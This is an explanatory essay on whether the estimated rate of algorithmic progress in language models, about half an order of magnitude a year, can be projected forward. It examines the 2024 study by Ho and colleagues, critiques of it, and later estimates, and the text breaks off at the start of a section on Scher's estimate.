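# Can the rate of algorithmic progress in AI, about half an order of magnitude a year, be projected forward?

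## What the figure says and the argument for projecting it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall in the amount of computation that developers need to train a model to a fixed level of performance. New model designs and training methods contribute to it, as does better training data in most measurements. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that for language models this requirement fell by a factor of almost three each year from 2012 to 2023. Forecasters usually round the figure to half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, where one OOM is a factor of ten, and many forecasts of AI carry it forward unchanged. Even if the measurement is correct, the rate will continue into the next decade only if whatever produced it continues too.

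### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

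Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

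The usual measure for pre-training is loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. Perplexity is the exponential of loss. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, meaning the model's predictions carry, on average, the same uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, treats the two measures as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

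Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity. Ho and colleagues started from one that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the errors due to a finite model and a finite dataset, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. Both error terms shrink slowly, and each further reduction in loss takes a multiple of the compute already used, so researchers measure compute in factors and orders of magnitude.

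### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A better algorithm reaches the same loss with less compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned this into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation compares two models trained with the same compute C, one with the old method and one with the new method, which performs better. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is an estimate of the compute the old method would have needed to match the new one. If the old method would have needed five times as much compute, the gain is 5.

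The measured gain depends on the older method used for comparison, called the reference algorithm, and can also depend on the amount of compute at which the researcher compares the two methods. A gain is scale-dependent if it changes with training compute and scale-invariant if it doesn't. Davidson and colleagues add that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be worth less overall than five times the compute, since many improvements help only with a narrow range of tasks.

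The same calculation gives a yearly rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The company calculates from the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms that those algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a gain of about threefold for the year.

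Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over the reference algorithm. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of it in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, because the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and image-recognition algorithms became 25 times as efficient. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, since it applied a rate from image recognition to AI as a whole.

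### The figure in its usual forms

Ho and colleagues reported that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A halving time of T months means that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 raised to the power 12/T each year, or about 3.61/T orders of magnitude.

| Halving time | Factor per year | OOMs per year | OOMs over four years | Factor over four years |
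|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (fast end of the interval) | 5.3 | 0.72 | 2.9 | about 780 |
| 7.2 months | 3.2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 7.6 months | 3.0 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 81 |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 64 |
| 14 months (slow end of the interval) | 1.8 | 0.26 | 1.0 | about 11 |

"Eight months", "three times a year" and "half an order of magnitude" are therefore three roundings of one estimate, and they differ by little compared with its uncertainty. After four years, training an equally capable model would take about 11 times less compute at the slow end of the interval and about 780 times less at the fast end. A later recalculation with updated data widened the interval.

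### How the figure became a forecasting input

Measurements of this kind began with image recognition. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that had set the standard in 2012, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, which is a halving every 16 months, or 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a statistical model of the field and estimated a halving time of just under nine months, or 0.40 orders a year. They argued that AlexNet's accuracy was a low bar and that choosing a low bar tends to understate progress. Ho and colleagues then applied the statistical approach to language models.

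The best-known use of the result is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The first chapter forecasts AI by "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude) and combines three trends. Training compute was growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and algorithmic efficiency by about another 0.5. The third trend, which he called "unhobbling" and did not put on the same scale, was progress in the post-training methods and tools that turn a raw model into a useful assistant or agent. From these trends he argued that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

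He based the 0.5 on ImageNet, where he thought the data were best, and on the estimate from Ho and colleagues, which he acknowledged had wider error bars. The nine-month halving time that Erdil and Besiroglu published for ImageNet comes to 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, which he rounded up. He also roughly estimated the algorithmic gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 at one to two orders of magnitude. Half an order a year for four years would give two, the top of that range. He explained the shortfall by noting that GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and that GPT-4 had reportedly finished pre-training in 2022, so the period held closer to two years of algorithmic progress than four.

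For the four years after GPT-4, Aschenbrenner projected a further two orders of magnitude from algorithms, with a range of one to three, which is almost exactly what the original confidence interval implies. People have repeated the central number much more widely than the range. In September 2024 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a talk by him with an abstract that gave "~0.5 orders of magnitude" a year for both compute and algorithms, and no interval for either. Models of a "software intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that produces them, also use the rate. According to *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, the research group where most of the 2024 study's authors worked, several estimates of how strong that loop would be assume threefold progress each year.

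Ho and colleagues, who produced the figure, were more cautious about projecting it. They wrote that progress could slow if past gains had been the easy ones, or speed up as investment and interest grew. In Epoch AI's summary of the study, they said it "remains unclear" whether similar rates would continue.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument for projecting the rate is as follows.

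1. The past rate was about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.
2. The rate came from discovery over time and not from growing compute.
3. The sources of the gains have not run out.
4. The figure covers what now drives capability.
5. The rate has not changed since the data ended in 2023.
6. The inputs that sustained the rate will keep growing.

If all six hold, a forecaster can add half an order of magnitude for each coming year.

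The premise about discovery is the least obvious, because "algorithmic progress" sounds like discovery by definition. But efficiency can also rise without new discoveries, because some algorithms give larger gains at larger scale. Davidson illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. In his invented example, the design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A company that adopts it and then trains ever larger models will record rising efficiency with no further ideas. To the extent that the historical rate arose this way, it was due to the growth of compute, and a forecast in which compute grows more slowly has to lower the algorithmic rate as well.

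Gains can also run out. Some past progress came from one-time changes, such as the switch from recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The trend continues only if the field finds more such changes or enough small improvements to replace them.

The figure of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year covers only pre-training, because Ho and colleagues deliberately left out post-training. Davidson and colleagues surveyed post-training methods as of 2023 and found that most improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Aschenbrenner counted "unhobbling" separately to avoid double counting. The data don't support using 0.5 as the rate for all AI software, and a forecaster who does so will probably underestimate progress.

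The data are also almost three years old, and there are signs of change. OpenAI recently published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. More compute also lowers loss, so the faster fall does not by itself establish a new rate of algorithmic progress, but it makes it harder to assume that the old rate still applies.

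Hernandez and Brown thought rising investment had probably been important in keeping up the pace they measured. Private investment in AI start-ups went from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. They pointed to computer chips, where doubling density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Aschenbrenner likewise thought that improvements would become harder to find, but that fast-growing research spending would make up for it during this decade. He expected algorithmic progress to slow once the growth in money and talent slowed.

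### The case from a decade of steady progress

The simplest reason to accept the projection is that the trend has already continued through major changes in method. Between 2012 and 2023, language modelling moved from recurrent networks to transformers, and then adopted a new rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Ho and colleagues checked for a break in the trend by comparing the rates of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster in the later period for every split, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. Their test was too weak to exclude smaller changes, but it showed no sign that progress was slowing.

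Image recognition had a similar history. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, and later designs raised the factor to 11, 21, 25 and finally 44, using different ideas at successive steps. Outside AI, Hernandez and Brown cite commercial software for mixed-integer programming, a family of planning and scheduling problems, which doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. They thought an algorithmic version of Moore's law was possible for such problems. They also acknowledged a weakness in the comparison, because the AI tasks they had measured all had heavy investment and widely recognised progress, which makes them a favourable sample.

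Aschenbrenner's advice was to "trust the trendline", and he put the burden of proof on anyone who expected a decade of improvement to stop suddenly. This is a good argument against a sudden stop, but a projection can also fail badly if progress only slows. If the rate fell to 0.26 orders of magnitude a year, the slow end of the original interval, algorithms would still improve every year, but four years would bring about one order of magnitude instead of the projected two. The record also contains no period in which training compute held steady, since it doubled about every six months over the same years. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not cleanly separate the effects of new algorithms from those of larger training runs, because the two arrived together.

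## How the 2024 study derived the rate, and how firmly the data fix it

Ho and colleagues obtained the rate by fitting one equation to the published results of 231 language models. The equation predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of its training text and the date it came out, and the rate of algorithmic progress follows from the fitted coefficients. The fit is good evidence that efficiency improved between 2012 and 2023, but much weaker evidence of how fast, because better methods and larger training runs arrived in the same years.

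Forecasters usually quote figures from the paper's March 2024 version. Later that year the team corrected errors in the data and published a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Several of the numbers differ between the two versions.

### Why the study used a statistical model

Hernandez and Brown's method tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so its estimate depends on the level chosen. A low level understates progress, because an early design can reach it with a modest amount of extra compute. If the level is high, an early design may be unable to reach it with any amount of compute, and algorithms then seem to explain almost all of the progress. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the work by Erdil and Besiroglu, puts the resulting spread in estimates at around a factor of ten.

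Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a scaling law with a time trend to many image models at once, so they didn't have to choose a level. They attributed 25–70% of the gains in image recognition to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data. Anson Ho, first author of the language-model study, described the drawbacks of this approach in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). The approach needs a lot of data, and good data are scarce, so the estimates are noisy. It also assumes a particular form of scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

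### The models and the tests

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 410 models from 226 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They needed each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training-set size. They left out models that look up text while running and models that had learned from a larger model's outputs, because they expected these to scale differently. That left about 231 models, and the main fit used at most three from any one paper.

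The perplexities came from Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, and from WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which consist of Wikipedia articles and share the same test passages. Researchers had used these three standard tests throughout the period, so old and new models had comparable scores.

Most of the models were small by current standards. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and GPT-3 used about 30 times the top of that range. In the revised version, Ho and colleagues reported that about 85% of the models were trained on the practice text supplied with the test. The rate therefore comes mainly from research models built for these tests, and only a minority resemble the general-purpose systems forecasters have in mind.

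Perplexity also changes for reasons unrelated to better algorithms. By the study's estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. When other researchers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a small copy of GPT-3, its WikiText perplexity fell from 8.27 to 5.59, equal to more than three years of progress at that rate. Switching from whole words to parts of words lowered perplexity by about 30% in one older network. Ho and colleagues argued that such effects were mostly noise or one-time changes, and that evaluation habits could hardly account for a 10% improvement every year. When they refitted the equation using only the 85% of models trained on similar text, the halving time changed little, from 6.1 months to 5.7.

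### The equation and the halving time

The study took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both of its error terms shrink with time:

L = E + (A/Nᵅ) · e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/Dᵝ) · e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

The symbols from the original law keep their meanings. Y is the model's publication date in years, Y₀ is a fixed reference year, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The new constant p is the yearly rate at which the error due to limited model size shrinks even if N stays the same, and q is the yearly rate at which the error due to limited data shrinks even if D stays the same.

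Ho and colleagues set E, the minimum loss, to zero because their data could not determine it. They fitted A and B separately for each test, since some texts are harder to predict than others.

The rate of progress comes from asking how much extra data or model size would have had the same effect as a year of waiting. One year multiplies the data term by e^(−q). With the old methods, a developer could get the same reduction by multiplying the training text by e^(q/β). Data efficiency therefore grows at the rate q/β, and parameter efficiency grows at the rate p/α. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add:

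growth rate of efficiency = p/α + q/β

halving time in years = ln 2 ÷ (p/α + q/β)

The first version gives α = 0.068, p = 0.004, β = 0.040 and q = 0.036. Then p/α is about 0.06 and q/β is 0.90, which sum to 0.96. Efficiency grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, and the halving time is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published median of 8.4 months differs slightly because the team refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data and took the middle result.

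The calculation divides small numbers by small numbers, so a shift of 0.01 in β changes the answer noticeably. In the first version, neither p nor q is statistically distinguishable from zero, with 95% intervals of −0.058 to 0.032 for p and −0.002 to 0.080 for q. The combined rate is better determined, because resamples that gave a low p tended to give a high q. The sum of p and q was positive in about 95% of all resamples.

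In the worked example, nearly all the progress is in the use of data, which would fit the view that better training text drove the gains. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that this was weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters, although the overall rate was more stable.

### Choosing among the variants

The equation above is one of 15 forms that Ho and colleagues tried. Some let only the use of data or only the use of parameters improve over time, some gave each test its own rate of progress, and some let the exponents α and β change over time. They combined each form with six settings of a penalty that discourages overfitting, for about 90 variants. To compare the variants, they removed one language model from the data, fitted each variant to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for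 every model.

The form with the smallest prediction error, an average squared error of 0.0485, gave each test its own rate. The authors preferred a form with nearly the same error (0.0486), which had two fewer constants and produced a single rate. This form accounted for about 91% of the variation in loss among the held-out models.

This exercise also produced the study's best evidence that algorithmic progress was real. A scaling law with no time terms had an error of about 0.063, 30% higher than with them. Knowing when a model came out therefore helps predict its loss, even when its size and training data are known.

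The data are less clear about the form progress took. In the revised version, a variant that gave transformers their own exponents had a smaller error (0.044) than the preferred form (0.047). The preferred form makes a year of progress worth the same factor at every scale, but under the variant the transformer's advantage changes with scale, as later experiments also found.

The authors rejected a simpler variant that replaced parameters and data with total compute. It gave halving times of one to five months, but it implied that a model with one parameter trained on 10²⁴ tokens of text would perform as well as one with a trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

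### What the fit gave

The study's preferred equation gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Summaries usually round this to 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. Pooling the ten best variants gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The narrower interval leaves out most of the uncertainty about which equation is right.

The estimated halving time changed little in several checks. It was 8.8 months when the equation included a minimum loss, 8.0 months when the team adjusted for vocabulary size, and 8.1 months when they allowed for similarities among models from the same paper.

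Changing the definition of training data had a larger effect. If D counts the text again on every pass instead of only once, the first version gives a halving time of 3.5 months. In the revised version, one form of this test showed no statistically significant progress. Ho and colleagues had good reason to distrust that definition, since some models were trained for hundreds of passes over the same text, and each repetition helps less than the last. When they discounted repeated passes, the halving time was 5.8 months, close to the revised main estimate.

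At the estimated rate, algorithmic efficiency grew about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Multiplied together, these gains give a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, training compute contributed a little under two-thirds of that increase.

The authors also divided up the improvement in perplexity using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. The algorithmic share was smaller in later comparisons, falling from about 19% between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3 to about 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. To explain the decline, the authors favor faster growth in compute spending over slower algorithmic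 progress.

They also warned that no pair of models in the data shows a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is a yearly rate compounded over nine years. The study offers no compelling evidence that modern methods could make a tiny model match a very large one.

To estimate the transformer's contribution, the team added a constant that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The data included 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The team estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, and the revised version raised the estimate to 9.6. Either figure equals roughly two years of average progress, or 20–23% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Hernandez and Brown had found a larger gain in translation, where a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system.

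To estimate how fast the field improved apart from the transformer, the authors fitted only the models that were not transformers. This left them with half the data, and the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. The result is compatible with both a steady flow of small improvements and a few large jumps.

The team tested whether progress had sped up or slowed down by fitting one rate before a chosen year and another after it. They found a pronounced difference only at 2017. This test can find one large, sudden change but could easily miss a gradual one, and there are only a few years of data after the latest year tested.

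### Why compute and calendar time are hard to separate

A model from 2022 usually had both better algorithms and far more compute than one from 2016, so the estimated rate depends on how much of the fall in loss a researcher attributes to compute.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that loss falls by 10% a year, training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and all laboratories use the same amount of compute in any given year. Nobody knows how much a tenfold increase in compute would lower loss if algorithms stayed the same. Here are three possible answers and the rate of algorithmic progress each implies.

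| Fall in loss from ten times more compute | Growth in effective compute that explains a 10% fall | Growth in training compute | Remainder due to algorithms | Algorithmic factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 2.0 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs | 32 |
| 10% | 1.0 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs | 3.2 |
| 14.6% | 0.67 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs | 0.17 OOMs | 1.5 |

All three answers fit the yearly losses perfectly. To choose among them, a researcher needs models that came out at the same time but used different amounts of compute. The real data contain such models, which is why Ho and colleagues could estimate a rate.

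But comparing models from the same year works only if their developers had equally good algorithms. Suppose that ten times more compute actually lowers loss by 10%, so that algorithms actually improve by a factor of 3.2 a year. One lab uses ten times more compute than its rival and also has better algorithms, worth another half an order of magnitude of compute. Its effective compute is therefore 1.5 orders of magnitude higher, and its loss is 14.6% lower. A researcher who assumes equal algorithms will attribute the whole difference to compute and conclude that algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.5 a year.

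If the laboratory with less compute has the better algorithms, the error goes the other way. The larger laboratory's lead in effective compute shrinks to half an order of magnitude, and its loss is only 5.1% lower. The same researcher will then underestimate the effect of compute and report that algorithms improve 32-fold each year.

A similar difficulty is that the time terms multiply the effective size of small and huge models by the same factor. Ho and colleagues doubted that progress was strictly the same at every scale. Some refinements probably stop helping as models grow, some recent methods may do little for small models, and older recurrent designs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. If the newer methods give larger gains at larger scale, part of the measured rate came from the growth in compute.

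### Whitfill's critique

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines the problem of unequal laboratories. Laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work, perhaps in small experiments. The data don't include the quality of those algorithms, so its effect gets mixed up with the effect of scale. Whitfill directed this critique at the 2024 study but thought the general lesson applied to almost every attempt to infer algorithmic progress from existing models.

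For a simplified version of the equation with only the data term, Whitfill proved that the direction of the error depends on the correlation between dataset size and hidden algorithmic quality. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the study understates progress. If they use less data, it overstates progress, provided the negative correlation is not too strong. Both patterns are plausible. Firms with large datasets tend to have skilled engineers, but a firm already ahead because of its algorithms has less reason to pay for more data.

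He then simulated the problem using the study's dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume, and he advised against taking the exact figures too seriously.

The note's most quoted number is a factor of nine, by which Ho and colleagues may have overstated the rate of progress in data efficiency. That rate is q/β, where β is the exponent that measures how quickly more data lowers loss. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, but controlled experiments, in which the algorithm stays the same, put it at about 0.37. Using the higher value makes the rate about nine times smaller.

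This divides the growth rate, not the yearly factor, by nine. A halving time of 8.4 months would become a little over six years, and progress of 2.7 times a year would become about 1.1 times. At that pace algorithms would contribute about a fifth of an order of magnitude in four years, and the projection would fail completely.

Whitfill called the calculation "very much a first-pass argument", and nine is probably too high. He changed β but not q, although the two constants have to account for the same yearly fall in loss. If β were 0.37 in his simplified equation, growth in training data of more than about 12% a year would explain the whole fall without any algorithmic progress. Leading models' datasets grew much faster than that, so the correction, taken literally, implies that algorithms got worse. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37.

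Part of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of scaling law. The experimental value describes how fast loss approaches a minimum, E, whereas the study's main equation sets that minimum to zero. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding a minimum hardly changed their exponents, though they acknowledged that they could not estimate the minimum well from their data. They thought the limited range of compute in their data was a likelier cause. Their fit implies that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, close to the −0.048 in a scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020.

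Selection could still bias the result substantially in either direction. To address this, Whitfill proposes running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding an outside event that changed laboratories' compute without changing their algorithms.

### The wider interval and the authors' replies

The revision at the end of 2024 had already made the estimate less precise. Ho and colleagues corrected data errors and changed how they pooled the variants. They had first pooled the ten best combinations of equation and penalty, several of which could share an equation. In the revision, they pooled one combination for each form of equation, so that the interval would better reflect uncertainty about the equation.

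| Version | Median halving time | Interval | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, preferred form | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months (95%) | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
| First, ten best variants | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 months (95%) | 2.9 (1.6–256) |
| Revised, preferred form | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 months (90%) | 3.9 (2.1–12) |
| Revised, all forms | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 months (90%) | 3.0 (1.4–133) |

The revised abstract rounds the last interval to "around 2 to 22 months", which is where later summaries get their range of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Rounding 1.7 months up to 2 cuts the top of the range from 133 to 64, so the upper limit means very little. Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the shortest halving times. They call the range a 90% interval in the abstract, but it is labelled a 95% interval in the table in Epoch AI's newsletter. An appendix to the revised paper gives a wider range, 0.9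 to 24.6 months, that appears to be the true 95% interval.

At the slow end of the range, 1.5 times a year, algorithms would add about 0.7 orders of magnitude in four years, compared with the two that forecasters usually assume. The revised paper's direct comparisons also point to slower progress than the central estimate. The compute needed to match an earlier model halved every 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and every 16.6 months for ALiBi, equivalent to progress of 2.0 and 1.7 times a year. Ho and colleagues did not rely on these figures because each comes from only a handful of models and depends on the performance level chosen.

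Whitfill also found an error in the study's code, though Ho said that fixing it did not change the numbers very much. Ho took the selection argument more seriously, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter that it was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He agreed that the assumption of equal software quality in every laboratory was clearly false, and he no longer thought anyone should confidently state a figure such as three times a year.

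He still defended "several times per year" as a description of the pace. He doubted it was a coincidence that different methods, including those in newer studies, all allow for rapid progress. He also pointed to gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. It used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from this he calculated an improvement of two to five times a year.

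The agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems, because nearly all of them use data on existing models and could share the same selection bias. The comparison with GPT-3 avoids part of this problem by holding compute roughly equal, so its result is hard to reconcile with progress of only 1.1 times a year. But it covers one pair of models on one test, and Ho acknowledged that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks. It supports substantial progress but doesn't show that the rate was 3 times a year rather than 2 or 5. Over four years, rates of 2, 3 and 5 times a year compound to 16, 81 and 625 times.

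## Estimates made since 2024 and what makes an estimate stale

Researchers have formally measured the rate several times since the 2024 study. Their central estimates range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, and most are higher than the 2024 figure. The 2024 study estimated the compute needed to reach a given loss in pre-training, while the newer work estimates the compute needed to reach a given level on benchmarks, usually after post-training as well. None of the newer estimates described here repeats the original measurement on later models.

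### When an old rate misleads

Three dates matter for any projected rate: when the data end, when the study was published, and which years the rate is used to forecast. For the estimate of about half an order of magnitude a year, these are 2023, March 2024, and the late 2020s. People usually cite the publication year, which makes the estimate look newer than it is. A forecast for 2030 extends the trend seven years beyond the data.

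An estimate is stale when its data end well before the period a forecaster applies it to. Its age makes it misleading only when the causes of the trend have since changed, or when developers have found a source of capability that it didn't measure.

Both kinds of change have happened since 2023. Developers began training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and put much more effort into reinforcement learning. Measures of pre-training loss leave out the gains from this work. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of Epoch's capability index nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when this shift began. AI systems have also started to do part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much they speed up that research, but Anthropic redacted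 most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A rate can also go stale without any visible event if it came from a one-time change that has finished spreading through the field.

The old figure is still widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. That range matches the interval in the study's first version, which later work widened to about 1.5 to 64. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of 6 times a year but uses 3 in its own calculation, to be conservative. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60.

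A low estimate of algorithmic progress is cautious for predicting how capable AI will become, but risky for a government that regulates training runs above a fixed amount of compute. If progress is faster than estimated, dangerous models will fall below the threshold sooner than the government expects.

### The *Rosetta Stone* estimate

The closest successor to the 2024 study is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author, Anson Ho. It estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

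Their starting problem was that benchmarks wear out. Models go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one scale, even models that never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units. According to Epoch AI, the data run to 17 November 2025.

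The team then related capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the team compared models of different sizes from the same family, trained with the same recipe. This partly answers Whitfill's selection critique of the 2024 study, because differences within a family come from compute, not from one laboratory having better methods than another.

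The three families with enough data were Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.39 gives 0.77 orders of magnitude a year, or about sixfold.

The result is very sensitive to k, the most important constant in the estimate, which comes from twelve models made by a single company. The rate is a factor of 4 a year using the value of k from Llama 2, 5 using the value from LLaMA, and 20 using the value from Llama 3.1. Including the statistical error for each family widens the range to between 1 and 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why extra compute had helped the Llama 3.1 models so much less, and they trusted that result least.

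The paper also reports several alternative methods:

- Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.
- Estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of from families, gives 2.7 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This is probably too low, because the fit credits compute with part of the gain from better algorithms.
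- A single regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20 times a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40.
- Sorting models into narrow bands of capability, and tracking the least compute used in each band, gives rates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.

The gap between 2.7 and 20 comes largely from whether the fit accounts for release dates when estimating the effect of compute. The 2024 study had the same difficulty. More models and better benchmarks haven't removed it, because compute and algorithms still improved together.

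### Two estimates near the old figure

Whitfill has also made an estimate of his own. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months. They worked out how much effective compute must have grown to produce that increase and subtracted the growth in training compute:

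growth of algorithms = (growth of time horizon ÷ γ) − growth of training compute

The estimate of γ, the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in compute, was about 0.45. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of that growth by γ gives the required growth in effective compute, about 14-fold a year. Training compute supplied about fourfold of this, which leaves about 3.5-fold for algorithms, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37.

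The result is close to the 2024 figure even though it covers post-training and practical tasks. But γ comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The authors measured the Llama models' time horizons less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks. They called the calculation "back-of-the-envelope" and warned against assuming that it applies to other models.

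*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used far more data, from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It fitted scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, to training compute, release period and developer. Matching a given score took 7.5 times less compute in the last period than in the first. The midpoints of these periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year.

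That yearly rate is an average, and the data don't show steady progress. The estimated gain was already as large in the middle period, so all of it came in the first half of the data. When Mertens and colleagues used only the 122 models from major developers, the gain was about 2.2-fold over the whole period and was not statistically distinguishable from no gain. They also left out reasoning models because they could not measure the extra computation these models use while answering.

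### Scher's estimate and the dispute over it

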